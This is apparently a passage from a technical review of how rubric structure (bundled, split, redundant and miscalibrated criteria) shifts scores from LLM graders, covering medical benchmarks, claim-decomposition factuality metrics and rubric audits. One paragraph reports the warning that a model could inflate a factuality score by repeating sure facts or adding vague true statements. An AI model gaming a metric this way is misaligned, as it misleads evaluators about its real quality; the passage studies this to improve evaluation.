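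The sizes of the effects measured in the experiments are unlikely to transfer to rubrics. Weber and colleagues used at most six attributes, while a rubric can have more than 20 criteria. Rubric experts may also write the criteria themselves, and someone who has just split one concern into four criteria may be more aware that they are related than a subject who is given a finished tree. But a long list makes it harder to keep track of total weights. In three of the decisions that Marttunen and colleagues examined, with 17 to 27 attributes each, the five to eight least important attributes together had as much weight as the most important one.

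Nobody appears to have published a direct test of splitting bias in language models that assign rubric weights. Such a test would give a model the same concern once as a single item and once split into parts, keep the rest of the list unchanged, and compare the concern's total weight in the two versions. Without that test, the human experiments are a reason to check a model's weights, but we can't infer from them which way the model errs.

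Some prompts make the adjustment nearly impossible, whether a person or a model assigns the weights. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses language models to support decisions. In a medical triage example, its prompt asks the model to weight an attribute's relevance to the principle guiding the decision from 0 to 1, where 1 means a strong relationship. The instructions don't ask the model to consider how many related attributes there are, so three overlapping attributes could each receive a weight of 1 and be overcounted unless a later step corrected the total.

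### Balancing the list

Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest avoiding the bias by structuring the problem in a balanced way. In a rubric, this would mean writing roughly the same number of criteria for each concern, so that equal starting weights favour no concern. But even with a balanced list, if two concerns deserve 80% and 20%, an author who moves only halfway from equal weights to the right ones gives them 65% and 35%. Authors may also invent criteria for a simple concern or drop useful ones from a complicated concern to keep the list balanced.

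Some analysts cited by Marttunen and colleagues have instead set the weights of the concerns before anyone sees the parts. This prevents the number of criteria from influencing a concern's weight, but it risks asymmetry bias if the author forgets how much a broad concern covers. Marttunen and colleagues also recommend reconsidering any list of more than 15 attributes and asking people to compare attributes from different branches.

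Numbers already filled in on the form may also influence the weights people assign. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) tested 320 people on the related task of judging how valuable different levels of a single attribute are. The analyst's starting point influenced their answers, and removing it or countering it with another starting point reduced the effect. The subjects did not assign weights, but leaving a rubric's weight fields blank, rather than filling in a 1 for every criterion, is an easy precaution.

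An author who has distributed points over her concerns can also weight the criteria one by one and compare the totals. If certainty gets 25% the first way and 41% the second, she can choose one figure and rescale the four criteria to match, though the comparison doesn't show which is right.

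## Experiments that rewrite the rubric and regrade the same responses

The most direct way to measure how a rubric's structure affects a score is to keep the responses fixed, rewrite the criteria and grade again. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Prithvi Dixit and Pedram Hosseini did this for three medical benchmarks. They studied bundled criteria, which put several requirements into one item. A conjunctive bundle requires a response to meet all of them, and a disjunctive bundle requires it to meet at least one.

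Dixit and Hosseini replaced each bundle worth *P* points with *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* points each. The same grader then judged the same responses against the new list. The split preserved each bundle's total weight, so extra weight cannot explain a change in the score.

### What a split should do to the score

Suppose a response meets *m* of the *N* requirements. After the split it earns *Pm*/*N* points. Before the split, a conjunctive bundle pays *P* only if *m* equals *N*, and a disjunctive bundle pays *P* as soon as *m* is at least 1. For a response that meets some of the requirements but not all, the points therefore change by

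$$\Delta_{\text{all of}} = \frac{Pm}{N} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{at least one of}} = -\frac{P(N-m)}{N}$$

When a response meets only some of the requirements, splitting a conjunctive bundle raises the score through partial credit, and splitting a disjunctive one lowers it. The score doesn't change if the response meets all the requirements or none. For a penalty criterion, *P* is negative, so both effects reverse. For example, a disjunctive penalty deducts the full amount for a single fault, and splitting it reduces that deduction.

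The four certainty criteria from the business-plan example can illustrate all four cases. Suppose the evaluator bundles them into one criterion worth 1 point, and a response marks which of its figures are estimates, does nothing else about uncertainty, and meets the other three criteria on the list. If she instead writes the concern as a penalty of −1 that lists four faults, and the response has one of them, the denominator under HealthBench's rule is three instead of four.

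| Bundle | Score when bundled | Score when split | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four requirements, +1 | 3/4 = 75% | 3.25/4 = 81.25% | +6.25 |
| At least one requirement, +1 | 4/4 = 100% | 3.25/4 = 81.25% | −18.75 |
| All four faults, −1 | 3/3 = 100% | 2.75/3 = 91.7% | −8.3 |
| At least one fault, −1 | 2/3 = 66.7% | 2.75/3 = 91.7% | +25 |

Splitting conjunctive bundles raised scores and splitting disjunctive ones lowered them, which helps to rule out a difference in leniency between short and long criteria as the sole explanation. A grader that was more lenient with short criteria would give more credit after both kinds of split, and one that was stricter with them would give less after both. Leniency could still affect the size of the shifts. If the grader was more lenient with short criteria, the measured gain from conjunctive splits is too large and the measured loss from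 disjunctive splits is too small.

### Results on three medical benchmarks

HealthBench Professional has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Its bundled criteria use the set phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following", so Dixit and Hosseini could extract the parts from the text. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the responses, splitting the "at least one" bundles into separate criteria lowered scores by 8.4 percentage points on the conversations that contained them. The drop was 8.2 points for responses by GLM-5.2. It was 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the Flash-Lite responses, so changing the grader nearly doubled the drop for the same responses.

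Conjunctive splits raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations they affected, the largest shift in the study, although the abstract describes the shifts as "up to 15.9 percentage points". The effects were smaller over the whole benchmark because most conversations contain no bundle of the given kind. Disjunctive splits lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and conjunctive splits raised them by 2.7.

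The verdicts on the separate requirements are consistent with the arithmetic. The software could split 219 disjunctive bundles, and in 52 of them the response met exactly one requirement. Each of those 52 had earned full credit before the split and earned only 1/*N* of it afterwards.

In a second set of runs, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash each graded all six models on the 512 conversations that every model had answered. Disjunctive splits lowered every model's score, by 4.0 to 4.5 points under Qwen and by 2.4 to 3.8 under GLM. Conjunctive splits raised every score by 1.3 to 2.7 points. With all bundles split, the two effects partly cancelled.

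| Model | Qwen grader: original | Split | GLM grader: original | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3% | 51.2% | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6% | 43.2% | 48.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 40.8% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 39.9% |

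The falls, calculated from unrounded scores, are 1.7 to 2.9 points with Qwen as the grader and 0.6 to 2.2 points with GLM. Five of the six 95% confidence intervals exclude zero with Qwen, but only DeepSeek's clearly does with GLM, so the net effect is less certain with GLM.

The shifts were much smaller on LiveMedBench, which has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. Disjunctive splits lowered the average scores of two models by 0.43 and 0.58 points, or by 0.18 and 0.27 when Qwen3.8 27B graded the responses. Conjunctive splits raised them by less than 0.2 points, or by about 0.6 when Qwen graded. Even on the affected cases, every shift was below one point.

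Part of the reason is that responses to LiveMedBench met exactly one requirement in only 9.5% to 11.4% of disjunctive bundles, against 23.7% on HealthBench Professional. The LiveMedBench bundles are also less certain, because the benchmark has no set phrases and a program had to find the bundles by rules. When two language models checked 150 of the criteria the program had split, one accepted 73% as real bundles with faithful parts and the other only 27%. List length may also contribute. LiveMedBench has about six criteria per case and HealthBench Professional about two per conversation, so a single LiveMedBench bundle usually carries a smaller share of the points.

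On MentalHealthBench, with 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, splitting all bundles mostly raised scores. Under the Qwen grader, all four models gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points. Under the GLM grader, three models gained between 0.2 and 1.8 points and the fourth lost 0.1. Only three of the eight confidence intervals exclude zero, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

The direction fits the prediction for penalties, which make up 53% of disjunctive bundles on MentalHealthBench (321 of 609), 45% on LiveMedBench and 11% on HealthBench Professional. But three benchmarks that also differ in language, list length and subject are weak evidence for a general relationship. On MentalHealthBench, penalty and non-penalty bundles are almost equally common, and the net effect also depends on their points and on how often responses meet their parts.

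### Why the models kept their places

The six models on HealthBench Professional ranked in the same order before and after the split under both graders. The four models on MentalHealthBench also kept their order. None of the 15 pairwise gaps between the six models changed significantly. Dixit and Hosseini also added a seventh model, Kimi K2.6, using the 313 conversations that all seven had answered. The order stayed the same under Qwen, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, which were only 0.3 points apart, swapped places under GLM.

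Under the Qwen grader, splitting the bundles lowered the models' HealthBench Professional scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points. The gap between any two models could therefore change by at most 1.2 points, and models further apart than that could not switch places. Changing the grader affected the ranking more than splitting the bundles did. The Qwen grader put GLM-5.2 ahead of Qwen3.8 27B by 1.9 points, while the GLM grader put it behind by 0.6. Each grader ranked the two models in the same order with both versions of the rubric.

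A weight-preserving split is also a mild change, because the parts together never carry more weight than the original criterion. On a list of 20 equally weighted criteria, splitting one into four this way can change a score by at most 3.75 points, while a weight-adding split can change it by 13. Dixit and Hosseini did not test rubrics that give a concern extra weight by dividing it or that repeat a criterion in other words, so the stable ranking is little evidence about those rubrics.

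### Whether the grader follows the wording

All regrading experiments depend on a grader that responds to changes in a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing what a criterion asked for while keeping the response the same, which should reverse the verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Some of these failures may come from poorly reversed criteria, which were written by a language model, Mistral-7B, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

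A grader that goes by its general impression of a response would tend to give every part of a bundle the same verdict. Then *m* is either 0 or *N*, and splitting the bundle changes nothing. Such graders would make bundling look less harmful than it is. This might be one reason why GPT-5.4 found a larger loss than Flash-Lite on the same responses, but the published results cannot confirm it. The graders in the medical study agreed well with each other on individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. This suggests that random error was limited, but graders can also agree because they share an overall impression.

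The wording of criteria may matter less when the grader has a model answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and removed the criteria and grading levels from the rubric, leaving only the official answer, and this made no measurable difference. But on six questions whose sources published no rubric, the judges gave nearly every answer much the same mark. A trait such as honesty rarely has an official answer, so this result is weak evidence that wording matters less when a trait is scored from a list of criteria.

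### When a bundle is what the author meant

A change in the score shows that the scoring rule matters, but not which version is right. Dixit and Hosseini accept that "all of" or "at least one of" may be what an author intended, and that clinicians would have to decide which version better reflects the quality of a response. They still advise benchmark authors to write bundled requirements as separate items and divide the points among them.

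That advice suits some bundles better than others. Suppose a criterion asks for the right drug, dose and frequency. Partial credit would give a response with the wrong dose two-thirds of the points, even though it may be dangerous, so the author has good reason to require all three. Partial credit makes sense if the bundle lists three independent pieces of lifestyle advice, because a response that gives two of them still helps the patient.

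Splitting a disjunctive bundle, a criterion met by any one of several options, can also put full marks out of reach. If either of two treatments is acceptable but a patient should not have both, a good response recommends one. When the criterion is split into two with equal points, that response earns only half of them. The denominator then includes more points than any sensible response can earn, much as it did for the chemistry exam with separate criteria for full and partial explanations. The original "at least one of" wording avoids this, but it works less well when the options are all worth doing, because a response gains nothing after the first.

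An evaluator can also keep a bundle whole and let the judge give a fraction of its points. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, tested a similar method to save money. Its rubrics are trees in which broad requirements branch into narrower ones, and the judge normally gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of the narrowest. In the test, the researchers merged each branch below a certain depth into one item and asked the judge to score it from 0 to 1.

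They tried this on only one submission, using an experimental judge. The full rubric for the task has 361 of these narrowest requirements. Merging everything below the third level gave an overall score close to the one from the full tree, at a tenth of the grading cost. Partial credit may have kept the scores close, since a merged branch graded all-or-nothing would usually have failed. The researchers also report cases where merging worked badly.

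### Cutting a text into more claims

Evidence about added weight comes from the related field of scoring factual accuracy. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to break a text into short claims and reports the percentage supported by a source such as Wikipedia. Each claim works like a criterion with a weight of 1, so splitting a sentence into more claims gives that sentence more weight in the score.

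In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues applied seven methods of extracting claims to the same biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models. The models are old, but the comparison concerns the scoring method. The table shows averages for five of the seven methods.

| Method of extracting claims | Claims per biography | Supported |
|---|---|---|
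| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, a grammar-based program | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |

The first and last methods give the same average, although one produces more than twice as many claims as the other, so the number of claims alone does not determine the score. Extra claims don't change the percentage if a method divides true and false statements about equally finely. PredPatt is the outlier, in large part because only 86% of its claims matched what the original sentences said.

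The averages don't show changes in the ranking. GPT-4 ranked first among the twelve models under six of the methods, but third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. About 17% of the claims that PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies were not in the biographies, compared with 6% for Alpaca 65B, whose biographies were much shorter. After Wanner and colleagues removed such claims, GPT-4 rose to second.

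Another swap probably occurs because dividing texts coarsely into claims triggers a length penalty, which lowers the score. Alpaca 65B leads InstructGPT by 44.0% to 40.1% with Wanner and colleagues' own prompt, but trails by 42.8% to 43.2% with the WiCE prompt. The original FActScore software penalises texts with fewer than ten claims, and the WiCE prompt yields only 10.9 claims in the average Alpaca 65B biography, so many biographies must fall below the limit. A second analysis removed fewer than 1% of these claims as unfaithful, and in it Alpaca 65B scored 47.0% and led again. Removing so few claims cannot raise a score by four points, which suggests that the second analysis did not apply the penalty.

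The wording of claims can affect a score more than their number. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) added missing context to each claim from the same set of biographies, for example by replacing "he" with the person's name. The number of claims stayed at 43.5 per biography, but the average FActScore rose from 33.0% to 46.0%. A criterion that the judge reads on its own can also lack context if it refers to "the figure" or "the condition" without saying which one.

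The differences in number are even larger for medical advice. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods of splitting answers into claims. On 300 answers to patients' questions, FActScore found an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. For an answer with the average number of claims, one claim is therefore worth 3.5 percentage points of the score under FActScore and 26 under VeriScore. VeriScore found no claims in 15% of the answers, so no percentage can be calculated for them. Huang and colleagues report that the accuracy score varies significantly with the method.

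Small faults within one method seem to matter less. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined how its software had divided 120 passages and found problems in 11. Correcting them by hand changed the scores of those 11 passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

### Partial credit and repeated claims

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) comes closest to testing a split against human scores. Its method stores a complex claim as a core statement with qualifiers, such as a date or a place. The researchers scored 157 ChatGPT-written biographies in two ways. The first counts a claim as supported only if the core and every qualifier are right, as in a conjunctive bundle. The second counts the core and each qualifier as separate units, so a claim with one wrong date still earns partial credit.

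With five models running the software, the average error against human scores was 9.2 to 10.1 percentage points for whole claims and 7.9 to 8.5 for separate units. This favours splitting claims, but the human scores were the percentage of short, single facts that annotators found supported, so a method that counts small units would naturally come closer to them. Splitting also turns a claim with two qualifiers into three units, so the experiment changes weight and partial credit together, whereas the medical study kept them separate.

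Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of counting the same unit more than once. From a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, their software may extract two claims, each with the qualifier that he played for Corinthians. If only that qualifier were false, the score would be 2/4 (50%) with the qualifier counted twice and 2/3 (67%) with it counted once. Over all the biographies, counting repeated units once reduced the average error by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

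Removing repeated claims also had a modest effect in the *DnDScore* experiments. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze filtered their claims with *Core* (2024), which keeps only unique and informative claims. The filter removed 38% to 52% of the claims, yet average scores fell by at most 3.7 points and in one case rose slightly. Because the filter removes trivial claims as well as repeated ones, these figures do not isolate the effect of overlap.

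These texts were ordinary biographies, whose writers had no reason to repeat themselves. *Core* warns that a model could deliberately raise its percentage by repeating the facts it is most sure of or by adding vague statements that are bound to be true. A rubric's author decides how often a point appears, so a model cannot exploit repetition in quite this way, but it can still learn which behaviour earns credit several times.

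*Rubricon* (2026) pooled overlapping criteria on a larger scale, combining five model-written draft rubrics for each task in four benchmarks without removing duplicates. It reused the judge's existing verdicts on the same responses. The average rubric grew from 20.6 criteria to 103.2, and the average correlation with scores from human-written rubrics rose from 0.364 for the best single draft to 0.402. Refined rubrics averaging only 32.3 criteria reached 0.428.

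Pooling helped here despite the repetition, probably because the five drafts together covered points that a single draft missed. The shorter list did better still, but it included new criteria as well as leaving out weak ones, so its lead cannot be attributed to less overlap alone.

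## What audits of existing rubrics find

The regrading experiments show that a rubric's structure can change a score. How much this matters in practice depends partly on how common structural faults are. Several research groups have audited rubrics to count them, reading the criteria and labelling what is wrong, usually without looking at any responses.

### Three faults and how auditors recognise them

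*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of rubric faults developed at the data company Snorkel AI. Three experts criticised rubrics in their own words, and a language model grouped the criticisms into candidate types. The experts then revised the types across 85 rubrics until no new ones appeared. The first version has eight types of fault and the current one has nine, three of which bear directly on the weight of a concern.

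**Redundant criteria** evaluate the same requirement. Auditors consider a criterion redundant if deleting it would change the distribution of points but not what the rubric evaluates. For example, an essay rubric might give 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand". A criterion that another one fully contains is also redundant, but criteria that merely depend on each other, such as "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests", are not.

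A **non-atomic** criterion bundles several requirements without a rule for partial credit, for example by awarding 10 points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging".

**Miscalibrated weighting** means that the points do not match the importance of the requirements. This category is new in the current version. One example task is a memo recommending whether to freeze a project. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, but 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15/16, or 94%. A better rubric gives the recommendation 5 of 9 points, so the same memo scores 44%.

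### Finding faults that researchers planted

Qi and colleagues tested whether measurements can reveal such faults by adding them to expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. They made 720 corrupted versions of 60 rubrics, covering every fault except miscalibrated weighting, which they tested separately.

To create redundant criteria, the researchers had a language model paraphrase existing ones without changing what would meet them. They gave each copy the same weight as its original, then rescaled all the weights to keep the total constant. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and five of them are copied, each copied criterion and its paraphrase together account for 13.3% of the points, up from 10% for the original alone, and each of the other criteria falls to 6.7%. To create a bundled criterion, the researchers had the model merge two criteria into a single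 all-or-nothing statement worth the points of both.

The researchers then calculated 17 measurements, which they call signals, for each rubric. The redundancy signal is the average similarity of all pairs of criteria with a similarity of at least 0.8. It responded to planted duplicates but not to any of the other faults. Because the average excludes less similar pairs, it measures how similar the near-copies are, not how many points they carry. A rubric with one pair at 0.95 therefore gets a higher value than a rubric with ten pairs at 0.85.

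A simple classifier identified the planted fault from the signals 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model asked to name the fault directly was right 56.7% of the time. The researchers tested the classifier only on tasks it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorising particular rubrics.

However, the classifier was given the change in each signal between the clean rubric and the corrupted one, while the language model was given a single rubric. Nobody auditing a published benchmark has a clean version to compare it with, so the signals may well be less accurate in practice. Real rubrics can also have several faults at once, whereas the experiment planted one type at a time.

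When the researchers merged criteria, the average relevance of the rubric's criteria to the task moved in the wrong direction, rising by 1.5 standard deviations and then further as they merged more. A merged criterion covers more of the task than either of its parts did. For example, if ten criteria each cover a tenth of a task, merging them into five pairs raises the average coverage from 10% to 20%, although the rubric's requirements stay the same. A developer who selects machine-written rubrics by average relevance will therefore favour those with merged criteria. Qi and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside average relevance.

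### Weights that run against importance

Moving points between criteria leaves the wording unchanged, so 16 of the 17 signals did not respond when the researchers planted miscalibrated weights. To detect this fault, they also used a panel of five raters who judged how necessary each criterion was. The content validity ratio, a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, summarises such ratings:

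$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number of raters who call the criterion essential and *N* is the size of the panel. With five raters, the ratio is positive if at least three call the criterion essential.

For each of the 60 original rubrics, Qi and colleagues compared the order of the experts' weights with the order of these ratios. They could not do this for 12 rubrics, because the panel had given every criterion the same ratio. For the other 48, the correlation averaged 0.195, so the weights followed the panel's ratings only loosely. In 10 of the 48 it was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less necessary.

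The panel consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the negative correlations mean that a language model disagreed with human experts. They don't show that one expert rubric in five is wrong. Criteria with a positive ratio carried 83.5% of the weight on average, so most points still went to requirements that the panel considered essential.

A negative correlation can arise even when an author sensibly corrects for splitting. Suppose she thinks accuracy deserves 60% of the score and tone 40%. She splits accuracy into four criteria worth 15 points each and keeps tone as one criterion worth 40. If the panel rates all four accuracy criteria as more necessary than tone, the correlation is −1, although accuracy and tone have exactly the weights she intended. This happens because the statistic compares individual criteria and doesn't combine the weights of the four that measure accuracy.

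### How often the faults occur

In the first version of RIFT, human annotators found redundant criteria in 26.3% of human-written rubrics and 23.3% of machine-written ones. They found bundled criteria in 26.3% of the human-written rubrics and 60.0% of the machine-written ones. These percentages match counts out of 19 human-written and 30 machine-written rubrics, so the redundancy rates probably come from five and seven rubrics. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the difference in bundling is large enough to take more seriously.

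In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini split bundles and regraded medical responses. They also applied the taxonomy to the benchmarks, using language models for the labelling.

| Fault | Benchmark | What the rate counts | Rates from different judges | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic | HealthBench Professional | 1,135 criteria | 11.4% to 29.6% (five judges) | 11.3% (majority) |
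| Non-atomic | LiveMedBench | 903 sampled criteria | 3.8%, 5.6% and 15.9% | |
| Non-atomic | MentalHealthBench | 880 sampled criteria | 4.0% and 1.7% | 1.1% (both) |
| Redundant | MentalHealthBench | 200 sampled conversations | 8.5% and 3.5% | 2.5% (both) |

A fault can look much rarer when counted per criterion than when counted per rubric. If 11.3% of criteria are bundles and they occur at random, the chance that a rubric contains at least one is 21% with two criteria and 91% with 20. Length matters even more for redundancy because any pair of criteria can overlap, and four criteria form six pairs while 20 form 190. MentalHealthBench averages only about four criteria per conversation, which may partly explain why its redundancy rates are much lower than those in the first RIFT audit.

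### What low agreement means for a single rate

On the 200 MentalHealthBench conversations, one judge flagged 17 rubrics as redundant and the other flagged seven, including five of the same ones. The two judges gave the same label to 93% of the rubrics, but chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.39. The redundancy rate is 9.5% if one judge's flag is enough and 2.5% if both judges must flag a rubric.

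When a fault is rare, even a fairly careful judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 3% of rubrics are redundant, and a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 6% of the rest. The judge then flags 8.2% of all rubrics, which is close to the higher of the two published rates, but only about three in ten of those flags are correct.

Both judges can miss the same faults, so requiring them to agree does not solve the problem. On MentalHealthBench, 12% of the criteria contain the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", which makes a bundle easy to recognise. Each judge flagged only about 6% of these criteria as non-atomic. On HealthBench Professional, one of these judges flagged 26% of the criteria with such phrases. The true rate of a fault can therefore be higher than any judge's estimate.

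The disagreement comes from the auditing task, since the models can apply criteria consistently. On HealthBench Professional, pairs of judges agreed on average at 0.08 to 0.30 for every fault, while models grading responses against those criteria agreed at 0.74 to 0.88. Whether a response mentions a drug interaction is a narrower question than whether two criteria "substantially" evaluate the same thing. Dixit and Hosseini therefore treat fault rates from a single judge as useful only for comparisons by that judge.

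Human annotators agreed better in the first RIFT audit, with a kappa of 0.70 for redundancy and 0.54 for bundling, although the published agreement rates could come from a check of as few as ten rubrics. Qi and colleagues compared a language model's labels with the experts' on 50 other rubrics. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real faults it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.64 for both faults. If these rubrics had the faults about as often as those in the first audit, flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.39 for redundancy and 0.64 for bundling. By this measure, the model had some skill at finding redundancy but almost none at finding bundling.

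*Rubricon* reports that neither of two ways of automatically removing duplicate criteria consistently improved the rubrics. Both relied on language models, which were asked to flag redundant criteria in several separate calls. Acting on every flag would have removed distinct criteria, while acting only on unanimous flags left duplicates in the rubric.

Using a formula instead of a judge to count redundant criteria makes the count repeatable, but the threshold is still arbitrary. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) measures redundancy as the share of criterion pairs whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. For rubrics that a language model wrote without examples, the share was 48.5% at a cut-off of 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.2. When the model first saw rubrics for similar questions, the shares were 66.3% and 17.0%. The share rose at both cut-offs, so the examples increased redundancy, but these figures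 don't measure how many of the pairs are duplicates.

### Counts that act as hidden weights

An auditor can find out more reliably where the points in a rubric go, because this requires only sorting and addition. *RubricRAG* prints one of HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, for a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. It has nine positive criteria, worth 75 points in total. Four of them concern getting emergency help or reaching a better-equipped facility:

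- The staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise (10 points)
- The user should work with the staff to arrange immediate transport (10 points)
- The user has limited resources nearby and should contact emergency services, get to a hospital or find someone who can help (8 points)
- Time is critical, and reaching a well-equipped facility can make all the difference (9 points)

No single criterion has more than 13% of the points, but together these four have 49%. Another criterion deducts 10 points if the response fails to advise the user to call for help and prepare for transfer. A response that meets every other positive criterion but ignores transfer scores 28/75, or 37%. If one 10-point criterion replaced the four, transfer would have 21% of the points.

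Transfer may well deserve half the score, since it could save the woman's life. The individual weights don't show whether the physicians intended that, because each weight applies to only one criterion. The physicians' rubric pairs a positive criterion for escalation with a penalty for failing to escalate, which Dhole and Agichtein describe as a recurring source of excess weight in machine-written rubrics.

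Whole benchmarks also have uneven numbers of criteria across categories. *DRACO* (2026) grades research reports in four categories, using tasks drawn from requests to the research tool of Perplexity, an AI search company. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* gives the number of criteria in each category and the points earned by Standard Council, which combines three models' answers.

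| Category | Criteria | Share of criteria | Points earned | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2,048 | 52.1% | 38.65 | 52.9% |
| Breadth and depth | 855 | 21.7% | 16.58 | 22.7% |
| Presentation | 556 | 14.1% | 12.53 | 17.2% |
| Citations | 475 | 12.1% | 5.24 | 7.2% |

The points are averages on a 100-point scale, before penalties. Neither percentage column gives a category's nominal weight. Citations make up 12.1% of the criteria but 7.2% of the points earned. The citation criteria may carry fewer points each, or the models, which had no access to search, may have done badly on them. To find the nominal weight, an auditor would have to add up the points available in each category.

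The distribution of points across categories matters most when two systems have close scores. Standard Council beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.47 points. It earned 0.56 more points for accuracy but 0.33 fewer for citations, so the lead would disappear if the citation criteria carried roughly 2.4 times as many points. The lead was already not statistically secure, since its 95% interval runs from −0.69 to 1.61. In the original *DRACO* comparison, Perplexity's own research system came first in every category, so it would have ranked first overall under any fixed set of weights for the four categories.

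### A rubric that favours correct spelling

A small study of Korean essays shows how much the distribution of points across criteria can affect a comparison, and the limits of that effect. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores for six student essays and 24 essays by four older models, including GPT-4o. Three students of Korean language and literature had graded every essay on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The model essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

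The rubric has seven criteria each for content and expression, and two for organisation. Expression is worth 50 points and content 40, although they have the same number of criteria. The official Korean framework that the graders adapted gives expression only 10 of its 45 points, or 22%.

Because the total is a sum, Park and Han could divide the gap exactly among the criteria. The largest contributions in each direction were:

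| Criterion | Points available | Students | Models | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register are worth 15% of the points but account for 44.7% of the gap. Every grader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, so spelling's effective weight would be zero in a comparison of the models alone.

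These two criteria widen the gap, but without them the models would still lead by 12 percentage points on the remaining 85 points. Park and Han also tried weighting all 16 criteria equally, which widened the gap to about 21 points, and weighting the three dimensions equally, which widened it to about 23. The second change also made two of the models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swap places.

Only an extreme change would put the students first. Their largest proportional lead is on creative content, at 3.06 points out of 10. Splitting that criterion into seven parts, each worth the full 10 points, would produce a virtual tie, with creative content making up 44% of all points. Splitting it into eight would put the students ahead. Creative content would also be a poor criterion to rely on, because the graders agreed much less about creativity than about the total score.

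The study includes only six student essays, so it cannot establish how students and models compare in general. The graders also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set were machine-written, and they may have chosen criteria that reflect the differences they had just noticed. If so, the distribution of points is partly a result of the same comparison it is used to make.

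### Flagged faults and changed scores

An audit can identify a fault that has never affected a score. Dixit and Hosseini used regrading to test only one fault, bundling, and they state that their study describes the other seven without showing that those faults change scores. Even a duplicated criterion can be harmless, for example when the models being compared all meet it about as often as they meet the rest of the list.

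The first version of RIFT reports that, in two collections of machine-written rubrics, a judge was more likely to disagree with humans about which response was better when the rubric had more faults. The correlation was only 0.16, with all eight types of fault counted together. It might also arise because difficult tasks lead to both faulty rubrics and disagreement.

A rubric can also distort a score even when it has no fault that auditors would flag. The business-plan evaluator's four criteria about certainty accounted for 57% of the points and reversed the order of the two models. Each covers something different, so none is redundant under RIFT's definition, and none is a bundle. Checking each criterion's weight against its importance could also miss the problem, since all the weights are equal. To find it, an auditor would have to group the criteria by concern, add up the points in each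 group, and ask the evaluator whether she meant certainty to count for more than everything else combined.

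## Tests of corrected weights against human preferences

An author who doesn't want to sort her criteria by concern can let software adjust the weights. Researchers test such adjustments on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled better. They score both responses under each set of weights and measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring response is the one labelled better. They keep the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, so any difference in accuracy comes from the weights.

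Suppose Model A's response to the business plan is labeled as the better one. Under the original list, A scores 75% and B scores 50%, which agrees with the label. Under the list with four criteria about certainty, B scores higher, which contradicts the label. If those four criteria share one weight, A scores higher again, in agreement with the label.

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher. If the evaluator adds four criteria that both responses meet, A rises to 87.5% and B to 75%, but accuracy stays the same. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a trait percentage is at the right level. It also doesn't show that 75% on one rubric means the same as 75% on another, because the test only compares responses scored with the same rubric.

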